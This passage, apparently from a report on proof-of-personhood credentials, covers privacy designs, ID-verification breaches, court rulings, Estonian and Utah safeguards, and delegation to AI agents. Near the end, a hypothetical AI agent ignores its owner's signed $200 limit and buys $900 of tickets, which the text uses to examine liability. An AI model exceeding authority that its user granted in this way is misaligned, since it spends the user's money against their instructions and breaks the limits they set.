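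EU law provides for pseudonyms, but they work differently from the tags in a personhood credential. Their design borrows from passkeys, which replace passwords with a key that the phone creates for each account. Alice gets a private login that no other site can recognise. She can also create a second one for the same forum, so the forum can't use pseudonyms to limit her to one account.

According to Proof of Talk, the digital rights group epicenter.works objected in March 2026 that the detailed rules had weakened the law's protection against tracking. The wallet now only had to hinder websites from linking a user's activity, rather than prevent them from doing so. The group also complained that the rules confined pseudonyms to logging in, which would leave services free to identify people afterwards. States made some concession in June, when they agreed that each could make the wallet's portrait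 photograph optional.

The EU's age-check app only proves that somebody is over 18. A security researcher bypassed it with a browser extension that made it accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly, so one adult's token could let in any number of teenagers. Zero-knowledge proofs would stop the issuer from recognising a token later, but the rollout enabled them only in a closed demonstration version. Both findings come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, as reported by Proof of Talk.

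The Canadian province of British Columbia offers residents a Person Credential, which they keep in an app called BC Wallet after the province has verified their identity. Lawyers have used it with a credential from their professional body to access court materials online. The Person Credential uses AnonCreds, a system that grew out of the same research as Idemix. The phone sends a new zero-knowledge proof each time instead of the province's signature, so websites can't link two visits and the province can't recognise the visits either.

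| System | Can two websites match a user? | Can the issuer help a website identify a user? | Can a website limit people to one account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU wallet | No, if the phone uses each copy once | Yes, if it keeps records | Only by asking who they are |
| EU age-check app | No, if the phone uses each token once | Yes, if it keeps records and zero-knowledge proofs are off | No |
| British Columbia's Person Credential | No, unless both ask for identifying details | No, unless the website asks for identifying details | Only by asking who they are |

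None of the three therefore does what Adler and colleagues want from a personhood credential. The missing piece is the tag that a phone computes from its secret and the website's name. Idemix can produce something like it, but the version of AnonCreds in common use can't. The EU app wasn't designed to count people, so its inability to do so isn't a fair criticism.

A state could technically add the tag, and it would then have the strongest one-per-person credential of any system here because it would start from a population register. It would also have to replace some cryptography, because the EU's formats commonly use the 256-bit curve that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe, and AnonCreds relies on RSA, whose safety cryptographers disagree about.

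For now, a forum in British Columbia that accepts the Person Credential can block second accounts only by asking for names and birth dates, which reveal who its users are. If it asks only for proof that a visitor holds the credential, it learns nothing else about them, but the same resident can sign up repeatedly.

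## Breaches, court rulings and regulators' decisions

A forum that collects names and birth dates to block second accounts, as a forum in British Columbia would have to, risks exposing that data in a breach. Several firms that check IDs have had breaches since 2024. Regulators and courts have also ruled on who may demand such data, and some of their reasons would also apply to an anonymous credential.

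### Sending in a passport to settle an argument

Users of Discord, a chat platform, could dispute a decision about their age by sending customer support a photo of a government ID. In autumn 2025 an intruder seeking a ransom broke into 5CA, an outside firm that handled some of this work. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder may have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users, along with names, usernames, email and IP addresses, and messages to support staff.

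The hackers claimed to have over 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told the news site The Record that such numbers were part of the extortion attempt. Discord refused to pay and dropped the vendor, 5CA, but did not disclose how long 5CA had kept the photos.

The leaked IDs belonged to people who had appealed. Discord users go by nicknames, so a file that links a nickname to a passport can do more harm than the passport alone.

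Any issuer of personhood credentials would need an appeals process too. By the earlier calculation, an iris register growing to 18 million people would wrongly reject roughly 160,000 honest newcomers, more than twice the number of users affected at Discord. Many of those rejected would have to prove they weren't duplicates by sending in the kind of document that the iris scan was supposed to make unnecessary.

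### Deleted after verification

Tea is an app where women warn each other about men they have dated. To join, they had to submit a selfie, sometimes holding an ID. In July 2025 about 72,000 images leaked, including about 13,000 of these verification photos, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). The rest came from posts, comments and direct messages.

Women had joined Tea to protect themselves from dangerous men, and the company had told users that it deleted ID images immediately after verification. But the leak affected women who had signed up before February 2024, so Tea had kept their photos for at least 17 months. Tea said it had stored the data to comply with law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying investigations. Some images still contained GPS coordinates, and somebody reportedly used them to map users' locations.

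### A hundred and fifty-three million licences

The largest case became public on September 1, 2026, when Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a dark-web service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Nexus used Krebs's own licence as its free sample. With permission, he searched for friends and relatives, and the nine he found had all travelled on or close to the dates on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and another person had visited a cannabis shop. Both businesses were customers of IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that performs more than 21 million ID checks a month.

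IDScan confirmed an intrusion that lasted from early April to September 2, 2026. Its notice included an instruction to search engines not to list the page, Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*.

IDScan had the scans because new accounts kept every record by default, and businesses on the Basic plan couldn't change this, according to Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*. Only more expensive plans let businesses delete scans on a schedule or store nothing, so a shop that only needed to know whether a customer was over 21 had to pay extra to avoid keeping a copy of her licence. Caesars Entertainment, which IDScan still listed as a client, said it had stopped using the system in February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to retain its data.

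The number of victims is disputed. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan gave a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people in a filing with the Illinois attorney general. The company hadn't seen all the stolen data and didn't explain its estimate. The two numbers could both be right if each person's licence appears about ten times on average, since a cannabis shop might scan regular customers' IDs at every visit.

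Krebs's scan dates from June 2025, ten months before IDScan says the intruders got in. Either the company had kept a car-rental customer's licence for at least ten months, or the intruders got in much earlier than it says. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year.

The harm goes beyond identity theft. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told Krebs that people fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection could be found through their photographs. Some of the stolen files include infrared and ultraviolet images, which document readers use to spot fakes. Experts warned that forgers could use these images as templates. The leak could therefore make the fake licences in the previous chapters' price lists more convincing.

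### Counting leaks

In November 2025, investigators from the news site Cybernews found an open database of about 1 billion records from 26 countries and linked it to the identity-check firm IDMerit, according to Bîzgă's *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (2026). Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database* describes the firm's objections and doubts about how much risk consumers faced. The number of people affected may also be smaller than the number of records.

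Sumsub, another verification firm, discovered in early 2026 that an intruder had got in through a malicious attachment in July 2024. The forum post *Sumsub, European KYC third party company, suffers a data leak* relays a trade-press report that names, email addresses and phone numbers were exposed but ID images were not.

Case reports like these are very good evidence of how a harm happens. They show that ID photos collected for one check have reached criminals, and they point to specific causes, such as support contractors, forgotten storage and retention by default. But we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many firms hold such data, how many breaches nobody has noticed, and how many people went through checks where the company promptly deleted their scans, which doesn't make the news.

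Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst who tracks makers of ID scanners, concludes from the IDScan leak that a kiosk that verifies an ID and keeps nothing can't become the source of a similar leak. His lesson is narrower and better than that of Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026), which goes too far in concluding that "there is no safe age verification". Keefner's group examined 26 vendors in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep ID images.

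The law does little to push vendors to delete ID images. Illinois requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's ID electronically but sets no time limit for keeping the image. Arizona's age-check law forbids keeping ID images but applies only to adult websites. On November 23, six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other verification firms, asking how they store and share data.

### What an issuer would still hold

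A personhood credential would move this risk from websites to the issuer. The table shows what data enrolment creates and how much of it the issuer could delete.

| Data | Why the issuer needs it | Can the issuer delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of a document, or photo of a face | To check the person once | Yes, as soon as the check is over |
| Record that a passport or tax number has been used | To refuse a second enrolment | Not while the limit of one per person applies |
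| Iris code or other biometric template | To refuse a second enrolment | Not while the limit applies |
| Documents sent in for an appeal or a lost phone | To correct a mistake | Yes, once somebody has decided the case |
| Commitment to the user's secret | To let the user prove membership | Only by cancelling the credential |

An issuer that followed the third column strictly could still leak the records in the second and third rows. If a thief could read them, they would show who had enrolled but not what anyone had done online. That loss would be much smaller than Discord's or Tea's, but it would last longer where biometrics are involved, since a person can replace a stolen licence but not an iris.

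The third column describes what an issuer could do, and Tea also promised deletion. An outside auditor can check that a deletion routine exists and works, but it is hard to prove that nobody made a copy.

### The orders against World

World, the iris-scanning system, has been the main test of how privacy law applies to proof of personhood. Torpey lists actions by authorities in several countries, and the table adds details from the regulators' decisions.

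| Place | Date | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent | Temporary ban |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Scans of minors, and problems with deletion | Temporary ban |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" | Order to stop scanning |
| Bavaria, for the EU | December 2024 | Inadequate deletion, and some data with no proper legal basis | Order to provide deletion and erase some data; World appealed |
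| Brazil | January 2025 | Payment undermines free consent | Ban on paying for scans |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Registration problems and reports of suspicious activity | Suspension |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Payment induced consent | Court order to delete the data |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Payment as "undue influence" | Cease-and-desist order; World planned to appeal |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Insufficient consent | Order to stop and to delete the data |

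Spain's High Court rejected World's challenge to the temporary ban, according to CADE Project's *Privacy concerns force Worldcoin to erase iris scan data*. Kenya's data protection office later confirmed that World had erased everything it collected there in 2023, according to Techpoint Africa.

Payment is the most common objection. World gave people its own cryptocurrency, WLD, for having their eyes scanned. According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, the Philippine order quotes a user who said they had registered only because of "the promise that I would get money or an incentive". The regulator also found that people received a technical 29-page privacy notice just before the scan.

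The laws in question require more of consent to biometric processing than of an ordinary bargain, though World could fairly object that people do many unpleasant things for money and we still call it a free choice. The person has to understand what they are agreeing to and usually has to be able to change their mind later. Someone who needs this week's rent is unlikely to read 29 pages first. The Thai investigation also found signs of a scheme in which people were paid to scan their irises for coins that others would use, according to Biometric Update. Some people may therefore have been paid to get a credential they never meant to use.

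Even if an issuer stops paying people for scans, as Brazil demanded, consent could still be a problem as more services require the credential. A person can go elsewhere if one forum asks for it, but if the big platforms, job sites and dating apps all do, agreeing to the scan is no more free than it was for somebody who needed the money. A widely required credential would probably need a statute behind it, as passports have, instead of relying on each person's consent.

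The deletion orders are the hardest to reconcile with the limit of one credential per person, because people could enrol again once World had erased their codes.

World replied that the Bavarian decision concerned old practices. Damien Kieran, then chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, pointed to the switch to split storage, according to Biometric Update. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, similarly told Fortune in October 2026 that people understand they don't have to hand their photos to anyone at World.

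Kieran's reply is a good answer to the fear of a Nexus-style leak, since a thief would have to break into more than one operator. It is a weaker answer to the legal complaint, because European law treats data as personal if somebody can use it to single a person out, and the split codes are meant to recognise people who have enrolled before. Splitting the codes also doesn't affect whether the person agreed freely.

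Spain fined the British identity app Yoti €950,000 over its use of biometrics, and Yoti halted the app there on September 10, 2026, while it appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain*). The company said it was leaving to avoid undermining its biometric security (Burt, 2026, *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*). Existing users kept the app but stopped getting updates, so the withdrawal did not clearly improve their privacy.

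### How a number spreads

Regulators mostly ask whether a company may collect data for the purpose it has announced. That purpose can change later, as it did with the US Social Security number. The government began issuing the number in November 1936 to track workers' earnings. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system of account numbers for individuals. The card carried the words "not for identification" from 1946 until 1972.

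By 1974 the US tax authority and the armed forces were using the Social Security number. Congress tried to slow its spread with the Privacy Act of 1974, which stopped government agencies from denying people benefits for withholding their number. The act exempted older systems and disclosures that federal law required. Two years later Congress let states demand the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences.

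Nobody planned a national identifier. Each office found it cheaper to reuse a number that people already had, and each new use made the next one easier. The main damage came when businesses began to treat knowing the number as proof of identity. Dozens of offices held the number, so it couldn't be kept secret, and a leak from any of them helped thieves impersonate people elsewhere.

Unlinkable tags would prevent this kind of leak, but more and more offices could still ask for the credential. A government issuer could also change the design later so that its credential reveals names.

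### India draws a boundary

Aadhaar spread much faster. India issued the first numbers in 2010 and described the scheme as voluntary. By 2017 the government was requiring an Aadhaar number for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones, even though the Supreme Court had said in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking one.

In September 2018, India's Supreme Court ruled on the Aadhaar identity system as a whole, in a case begun by a retired judge, K. S. Puttaswamy. Four of the five judges upheld the system but limited what people could be required to use it for.

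| Use | Could the state require Aadhaar? |
|---|---|
| Subsidies and benefits paid for by the central government | Yes |
| Tax returns | Yes |
| Bank accounts | No |
| Mobile phone contracts | No |
| School admissions and national exams | No |
| Checks by private companies under a contract | No |

The majority asked whether each requirement had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate to that aim. The phone rule rested on a government circular with no proper law behind it. The bank rule was meant to stop money laundering, but the majority objected that it treated every resident as a suspect. South Korea's judges had made much the same complaint about real names. The majority also cut how long the authority could keep records of people's checks from five years to six months.

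The majority knew that biometric checks for welfare would fail some people, but thought the state should fix the failures rather than give up the programme. The full results of the Jharkhand trial, which came later, make that view look optimistic. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act.

Parliament loosened the limits within a year, amending the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar checks with the customer's consent. In 2025 the government opened the system to private companies that provide services in the public interest. These uses are legally voluntary, but a customer may feel she has little choice if her bank can enrol her in two minutes with Aadhaar and in two weeks without it.

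### Age checks in the US Supreme Court

The American case closest to a proof-of-personhood law is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025. Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the US Supreme Court justices disagreed mainly over how strictly to test a Texas law requiring age checks on sites with sexual material harmful to minors. Under strict scrutiny, a state has to show that no less restrictive method would work, and the court had applied that standard in 2004 to a federal law on the same subject. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. He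 reasoned that minors have no right to this material, that a state may enforce an age limit, and that an age limit does not work without a check, such as the ID people already show to buy alcohol.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accepted the law's aim but wanted strict scrutiny. She argued that sending your details to a porn site isn't like showing a card at the door, because the operator might sell them or be hacked. The IDScan breach supports her point about hacking, but most of those scans seem to have come from shop counters, so showing a card in person is now more likely to leave a record than both sides assumed.

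The majority's reasoning wouldn't easily stretch to a law requiring proof of personhood to post comments. Texas could demand proof of age because one group of visitors had no right to what was on the page. Everybody has a right to comment on politics, so there is no similar group for a personhood check to keep out. (An AI agent might be one, but its owner would argue that the speech is theirs.)

### Leaflets, permits and petitions

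Older rulings protect people who want to speak anonymously. In 1960 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule requiring every handbill to name those responsible for it. In 1995 it sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Two years later a federal judge applied the principle to the internet and blocked a Georgia law against using a false identity online.

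A mandatory personhood credential wouldn't break the rule in McIntyre's case, because readers would never learn the writer's name. A closer comparison is a 2002 case about the village of Stratton, Ohio, which required anyone going door to door for a cause to get a permit from the mayor's office. Permits were free, and officials didn't favour some causes over others. The court still struck the rule down, by eight votes to one, because applicants had to give up their anonymity, some people would refuse on principle to ask permission to speak, and anyone who decided on a Sunday to talk to the neighbours about the mayor would have to wait for a permit.

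A well-designed credential answers the first of those objections. But it would still shut out people who refuse to be scanned or whose phones are broken, so an American law requiring every forum to demand one would face a serious First Amendment challenge. A forum could choose to demand one without violating the First Amendment, which restricts governments and not private websites.

The Supreme Court treated official petitions differently in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), where people who had signed a petition to put a Washington state law to a referendum wanted to keep their names from the public. It ruled against them eight to one, partly because the state has to be able to catch forged and duplicate signatures. If a state may publish signers' names for that reason, it should be able to ask them for an anonymous proof that each has signed only once. That argument covers petitions with legal force,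 but most online petitions have none, so signing one is much more like handing out McIntyre's leaflet.

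## Rules and institutions: who issues, who may ask, who answers

If a state may ask petition signers for an anonymous proof, somebody has to issue it, and somebody has to be accountable when something goes wrong. Other services will also want to ask for it.

### Four positions

China's government wants people to have a verified legal identity for most online services. In 2024 its police ministry and internet regulator proposed the national system behind today's online number, which Adler and colleagues describe as a way to tie online activity to legal identities. South Korea's government held a similar view until 2012. The best argument for requiring a legal identity is redress, because someone defamed by a stranger can't sue an anonymous tag, even if a website can ban it.

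The main objection to a register linking names to posts is that it gives enormous power to whoever can open it, and South Korea got little in return. Supporters can reply that the names could stay sealed until a court orders their release. That is a sensible design, but it works only if officials respect the seal. Estonia is a democracy with an unusually good digital government, yet agencies there looked into bank accounts for over a year before anyone established that they had no proper legal basis.

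Adler and colleagues think a service can limit accounts and keep out rule-breakers without knowing users' names. They also argue that doing nothing can harm privacy, since institutions overwhelmed by bots may resort to identity checks that record everything people do. They would let a personhood credential replace an ID check where a service needs to know only that a user is a person.

An optional credential may not stay optional for long. Adler and colleagues cite an "unraveling" result from economics, in which people who stay silent look suspect if trustworthy parties can easily prove that they are trustworthy. They count this as a benefit when the silent party is an AI agent, but it also applies to people. Suppose a forum has 900 people and 100 bots, and no bot can get a credential. If a quarter of the people verify, 13% of the unverified accounts are bots. If 95% verify, 69% are. The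 45 people who couldn't or wouldn't enrol then look like bots because so many others verified.

Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials for extra features and leaving the basic service open to everyone. That helps people without credentials, but they also suggest letting users screen out unverified accounts. If most readers did that, unverified people could still post, but hardly anyone would see their posts.

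The economist Glen Weyl and Puja Ohlhaver, who later led the Idena post-mortem, prefer proofs that draw on many social ties. In *Decentralized Society* (2022), they and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that schools, employers and clubs could each vouch for their members with tokens that the members can't sell. Idena is the best argument for this. A one-per-person check counts 500 people in a puppeteer's pool as separate individuals, but a map of their ties might show that they all depend on the same operator. A voting system could then give less weight to people who share the same ties.

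The same discount would hurt real communities. If a tightly connected group counted as the square root of its size, 500 puppets would get about 22 votes, and so would a village of 500 people who all belong to one church. The usual reply is to count many kinds of ties, so that villagers with different jobs and hobbies look less alike. That works better for people with many social ties than for a refugee who arrived last week. It also gives power to the groups that vouch for people, because a church that expels a member can also lower that person's standing elsewhere.

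Digital-rights groups mostly oppose any general requirement. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union worries about how easy it will become to ask for digital ID. In *Utah Passes Nation's Strongest Digital Identity Bill* (2026), he predicts that companies will demand it at every turn and that consent will mean little, because the choice will amount to "if you don't consent we won't provide you with any services". Without a general requirement, forums would keep relying on pseudonyms with a track record, such as Reddit accounts with their "karma" scores, and on moderators who know their own members. The moderator who removed the agent from DiResta's group chat simply announced a humans-only policy.

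But websites already make demands of visitors that no law requires. Mozilla's *PACT*, a proposal from the maker of the Firefox browser, describes sites that respond to bots by asking visitors for an email address, a login through another company, or to turn off their VPN. Stanley favours legal limits on such demands, citing New Hampshire, which forbids anyone to scan or store data from a driving licence without the state's authorisation, and New Jersey, which lists the permitted reasons for scanning one. Such laws are a good remedy for needless ID checks, but they don't help a site that has to count people, because one person may hold a thousand accounts with excellent reputations.

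### Who can end a person's standing

Whatever position a government or platform takes, someone has to decide who issues the proof and what happens to people who lose it. The table compares the main choices.

| Choice | Who gains power | Who can end a person's standing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State issuer | The agency that runs the register | The agency, within limits set by law | An ombudsperson or court, where these work |
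| Private issuer | The company and its investors | The company, under its terms of service | Customer support, arbitration or another provider |
| One issuer | That issuer, over everyone | That issuer, everywhere at once | Only to the issuer, unless the law creates an outside body |
| Several issuers | Services, which choose the issuers they accept | Each issuer, for its own credential | Enrolling with another issuer |
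| Compulsory proof | Whoever writes the rule | The issuer, for every service the rule covers | Has to be a legal right, since the person can't go elsewhere |
| Optional proof | Services, which decide how to treat the unverified | Each service, for its own site | Using another service or another kind of proof |
| One per person worldwide | An issuer that no single country controls | The issuer, or a state that bans its equipment | No obvious court |
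| One per person locally | The state or community that defines membership | The same state or community | Local courts or fellow members, with little for outsiders |

A compulsory credential from a single private company would be the worst combination in the table, because the company could shut a person out of everything, with no appeal except to its customer support. DiResta points out that governments, despite the dangers of surveillance, have spent decades building procedures for correcting mistakes. She also expects issuers to seek growth, which could leave a few of them controlling access to work and payments.

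An issuer of unlinkable credentials can't punish someone for what they write, because it can't see which account is theirs. But it can refuse to enrol them or cancel their credential for some other reason. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents, for example by taking control of the enrolment machines. This might be easier than tracing the dissidents' posts.

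Phone and computer makers could also become issuers. In 2022 Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which let a website check that a visitor is using an approved device without linking the visitor's visits. Google proposed a broader scheme, Web Environment Integrity, that would have let websites verify a visitor's browser, operating system and device, but abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla objects that such schemes would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few companies. Mozilla competes with both firms' browsers, but it's hard to dispute that anyone building a new browser would need their approval. A device check also proves only that somebody bought a device, so a rich attacker could pass it many times by buying many phones.

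### Estonia's record of who looked

Estonia's audit logs, which show citizens who has accessed their data, are in practice neither mandatory nor complete. DiResta recommends the country as a model because it has "mandatory audit logs".

Estonia's data tracker is a page on the state portal where people can see which agencies have looked up their records, when and why. If a doctor reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity, the neighbour can find the entry and complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. Plantera reports in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* that the fines are typically no more than €100 and that the main deterrent is knowing that the system records every lookup. The tracker doesn't cover private companies.

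Each database's owner has to build its own connection to the tracker, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*. Nine years after the service opened, it covers 22 databases. The government has approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), so the tracker now covers about 7% of the databases the government wants it to.

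The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, credits the tracker with revealing several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. It also exposed software that automatically requested more data than it needed, so people found doctors in their logs whom they hadn't visited, according to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*.

Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who reviews whether the state obeys the constitution, uncovered the largest known abuse. She found that agencies had made tens of thousands of bank queries without a proper legal basis between January 2024 and February 2025. Some agencies could see full transaction histories. When a new register replaced an older one, every agency that had used the old system automatically got access to the new one, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*.

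The number of queries can be far higher than the number of people checked. Member of parliament Maris Lauri explains in ERR News' *Reform MP* that an official who doesn't know where somebody banks asks eight or nine banks, and that each detail counts separately, so an inquiry about one person can produce more than 60 entries. At that rate, 30,000 queries would concern 500 people. She also confirms that the state hides some queries from the people concerned, for instance during criminal investigations.

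Pakosta responded by cutting off access. In 2025, the financial intelligence unit and the tax authority lost the right to use the register to prevent money laundering and tax fraud, and neither got it back for more than a year. The head of the intelligence unit said that if fraudsters sent stolen Finnish money to an Estonian account, he would have to tell Finland that "we cannot tell you where the money went", according to Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026).

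In October 2026 the ministry also suspended the police and the security service's access to the enforcement register because they had missed a deadline to connect to the tracker. The tax authority and the bailiffs met the deadline and kept their access (Daily Baltic, *Estonia suspends police agencies' access to enforcement register*, 2026). The security service has since asked for an exemption, arguing that the law doesn't require the tracker for its security work (Daily Baltic, *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register*, 2026).

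Losing access seems a much stronger sanction than a €100 fine, and the same rule could protect a credential issuer's list of used passport numbers or iris codes. People could see each time staff looked up their entry, and an outside authority could suspend the access of any office that didn't log its lookups. The log would need to have few exceptions. Madise warned in ERR News' *Justice chancellor* that people can't defend their rights if they never learn that officials looked at their data.

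### Utah's limits on the issuer

Utah has tried to stop the state from collecting such records. Its digital identity law, SB 275, passed the Senate 25 to 0 and the House 70 to 0, according to the advocacy group Blockchain Commons. The law took effect on May 6, 2026. The credential it creates certifies a person's name, birth date, photograph and address, so it isn't a personhood credential, but many of its safeguards would suit one.

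*Utah SB 275* (2026), published by the State of Utah, limits the issuer in several ways:

- **Choice.** Nobody has to get the digital ID. State bodies can't withhold services from people who use a physical document, or reward people for using the digital one.
- **Tracking.** The ID may not contain any mechanism that lets the issuing department see where people use it.
- **Revocation.** The department can cancel an ID only if somebody has compromised it, if the department issued it by mistake or because of fraud, or if the holder asks. Bad behaviour online isn't on the list.
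- **Records.** The phone app keeps a log of what the holder showed to whom, and only the holder can open, export or delete it.
- **Loyalty.** The department, app makers and businesses that check the ID must not handle its data in ways that harm the holder or conflict with their interests.

Estonians can see a log of what officials looked at, while Utah's log lists what ID holders themselves disclosed. Stanley warns that an abusive partner who gets hold of the phone can use a log like Utah's to see every clinic and lawyer's office that has checked the ID. He recommends that apps delete the log after a few days or weeks unless the holder chooses otherwise.

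Someone with a complaint can take it to the state's data privacy ombudsperson, who can refer it to the attorney general. The attorney general can then sue for damages on the person's behalf. The law gives individuals no right to sue, which Stanley considers a serious gap because attorneys general often lack staff or political will. He also notes that a company only has to state a purpose for asking, and the law doesn't say which purposes are good enough. A private business may also give worse service to people who show a plastic card.

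Utah's ban on tracking is stronger than a promise because it applies to the system's design, and auditors can look for a forbidden mechanism in the software. The law schedules an audit to begin in January 2028 and finish by that October, though a legislative committee sets the priorities. Until then, the law is evidence that a legislature can agree on such rules, but not that they work. It also requires applicants to live in Utah and be lawfully present in the United States. If websites came to rely on this ID as proof that someone is human, they would exclude undocumented migrants.

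### When the visitor is somebody's agent

Millions of people now use personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots to shop, book and write for them. A rule that admits only humans would block these people along with the spammers. The blockchain governance network BGIN argues in *Proof of Personhood* that an agent acting for a person isn't a Sybil attack. That is right as long as the agent doesn't give its owner extra votes or tickets.

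Suppose a concert site sells each person at most four tickets, and Alice wants an agent to buy some.

1. **Prove personhood.** Alice's phone shows the site a proof from her personhood credential, along with her tag for that site.
2. **Sign a limited authority.** The agent has its own cryptographic key. Alice signs a statement that whoever holds this key may buy up to two tickets, for no more than $200, until Friday.
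3. **Present it.** The agent sends the site Alice's statement and uses its key to show that it is the agent she named.
4. **Count.** The site checks the signature, the limits and the date, then counts the purchase against the allowance for Alice's tag.
5. **Revoke.** If Alice changes her mind, she cancels the authority. The site has to check for cancellations, or the authority has to expire so quickly that it hardly matters.

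The count prevents Alice from gaining anything by running more agents. Suppose she authorises three agents to buy four tickets each. If the first buys three, the second can buy only one and the third none. A site that counted agents instead of people would sell her twelve. Adler and colleagues suggest the same approach for auctions, where one buyer might use several agents to make low offers and convince a seller that an item is worth little. The seller needs to know that the offers come from one person but doesn't need that person's name.

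Privacy is harder to keep in the second and third steps than in the first. If Alice signs every authorization with the same key, the concert site and a dating site can tell she is the same person, as they could with a reused EU wallet signature. They can also do this if her agent uses one permanent name everywhere. Her phone therefore has to use a different key for each site or hide the signature inside a zero-knowledge proof, and her agent needs separate identities too.

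None of this helps a site that wants no agents at all, because a person can sign up and then let an agent type. Adler and colleagues admit that a dating app would have a hard time noticing, and suggest watching for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. A site would do better to ban agents only where it matters that a human is writing, and to count them everywhere else.

### The standards on offer

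Several groups proposed technical standards for this in 2026, two of them under the name PACT. Mozilla's PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, is based on the premise that most websites don't need to know whether a visitor is human if they can limit how much each visitor does. Mozilla discussed the idea in May with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others at a meeting of the web standards body W3C.

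In Mozilla's outline, a company that already has a relationship with a user, such as a VPN provider she pays, acts as an "Anchor" and vouches for her by giving her browser tokens. When she visits a new site, her browser swaps a token for a pass from a "Moderator", which may be the site itself or a service that works for many sites. The Moderator learns that an Anchor it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. The pass contains a hidden counter that the Moderator can raise for good behaviour or lower for abuse, without seeing its value or recognising her.

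An agent can carry its user's pass, so whatever it does counts against the user. The company that runs the agent can instead act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, and sites would decide whether to accept that Anchor.

PACT doesn't limit anyone to one pass. Mozilla acknowledges that because the Moderator can't tell a strong Anchor from a weak one, it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, in practice the one that suits the weakest Anchor. Mozilla considers phone numbers scarce enough to use, but a text-message code for X costs 10 cents, so a Moderator that accepted numbers that weak would have to start everyone with very little.

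A Moderator that served many sites would also have a lot of power, since bad behaviour on one would reduce a person's access to them all. Mozilla's outline includes no way to appeal. A user with another token could presumably get a fresh pass, which would help people the Moderator had penalised by mistake but also let others escape penalties they deserved.

The other *PACT*, short for Private Agent Consent and Trust Profile (Valverde, 2026), deals with permissions. It extends OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one app use your account on another. An owner grants the agent specific powers with usage limits, and riskier actions require stricter consent. Anyone can submit a draft of this kind to the internet's standards body, and this version expired on October 20, 2026.

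*Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a proposal from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, comes closest to the five steps above. It would tie every agent to a real, unique person without revealing anything about them, and grant the agent authority only briefly and for one task. But the agent's own identity could be permanent, so the design depends on preventing that identity from being used to link the owner's pseudonyms. Ethereum developers already have this problem, because one standard there creates a permanent public record of which agents deal with which clients. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes adding a privacy layer to that standard, so that an agent could prove a claim such as personhood without adding to the record.

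World is selling a product while the others are still drafting. Singal reports that World's October 2026 tools for banks combine a check that a live person is in front of the camera, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. The agent check is only as strong as the level of World ID behind it. A bank also has less need than a concert site to check that each user is a different person, because it already knows its customer's name, but it does need to know whether the customer authorised a particular payment.

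### Two tickets for nine hundred dollars

If Alice's agent ignores her instructions and buys two tickets for $900, whether she has to pay depends largely on what the seller could see.

In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software make a contract for its user even if no human looked at the deal, so Alice can't get out of it just by saying she never saw the price. Under the law of agency, which judges developed for human agents, people are bound when they let a seller believe their agent had authority, unless the seller knew the agent was exceeding it. Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI agents. If they do apply, a signed limit of $200 protects Alice, because the site read it and sold the tickets anyway.

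If Alice had instead given the agent her password and card number, the purchase would have looked like her own to the site, and she would probably have to pay. Similarly, US rules on debit payments make someone who lends their card to a friend responsible for what the friend spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until they tell the bank to stop accepting the friend's payments. It is an open question whether the rules would treat an AI agent like the friend.

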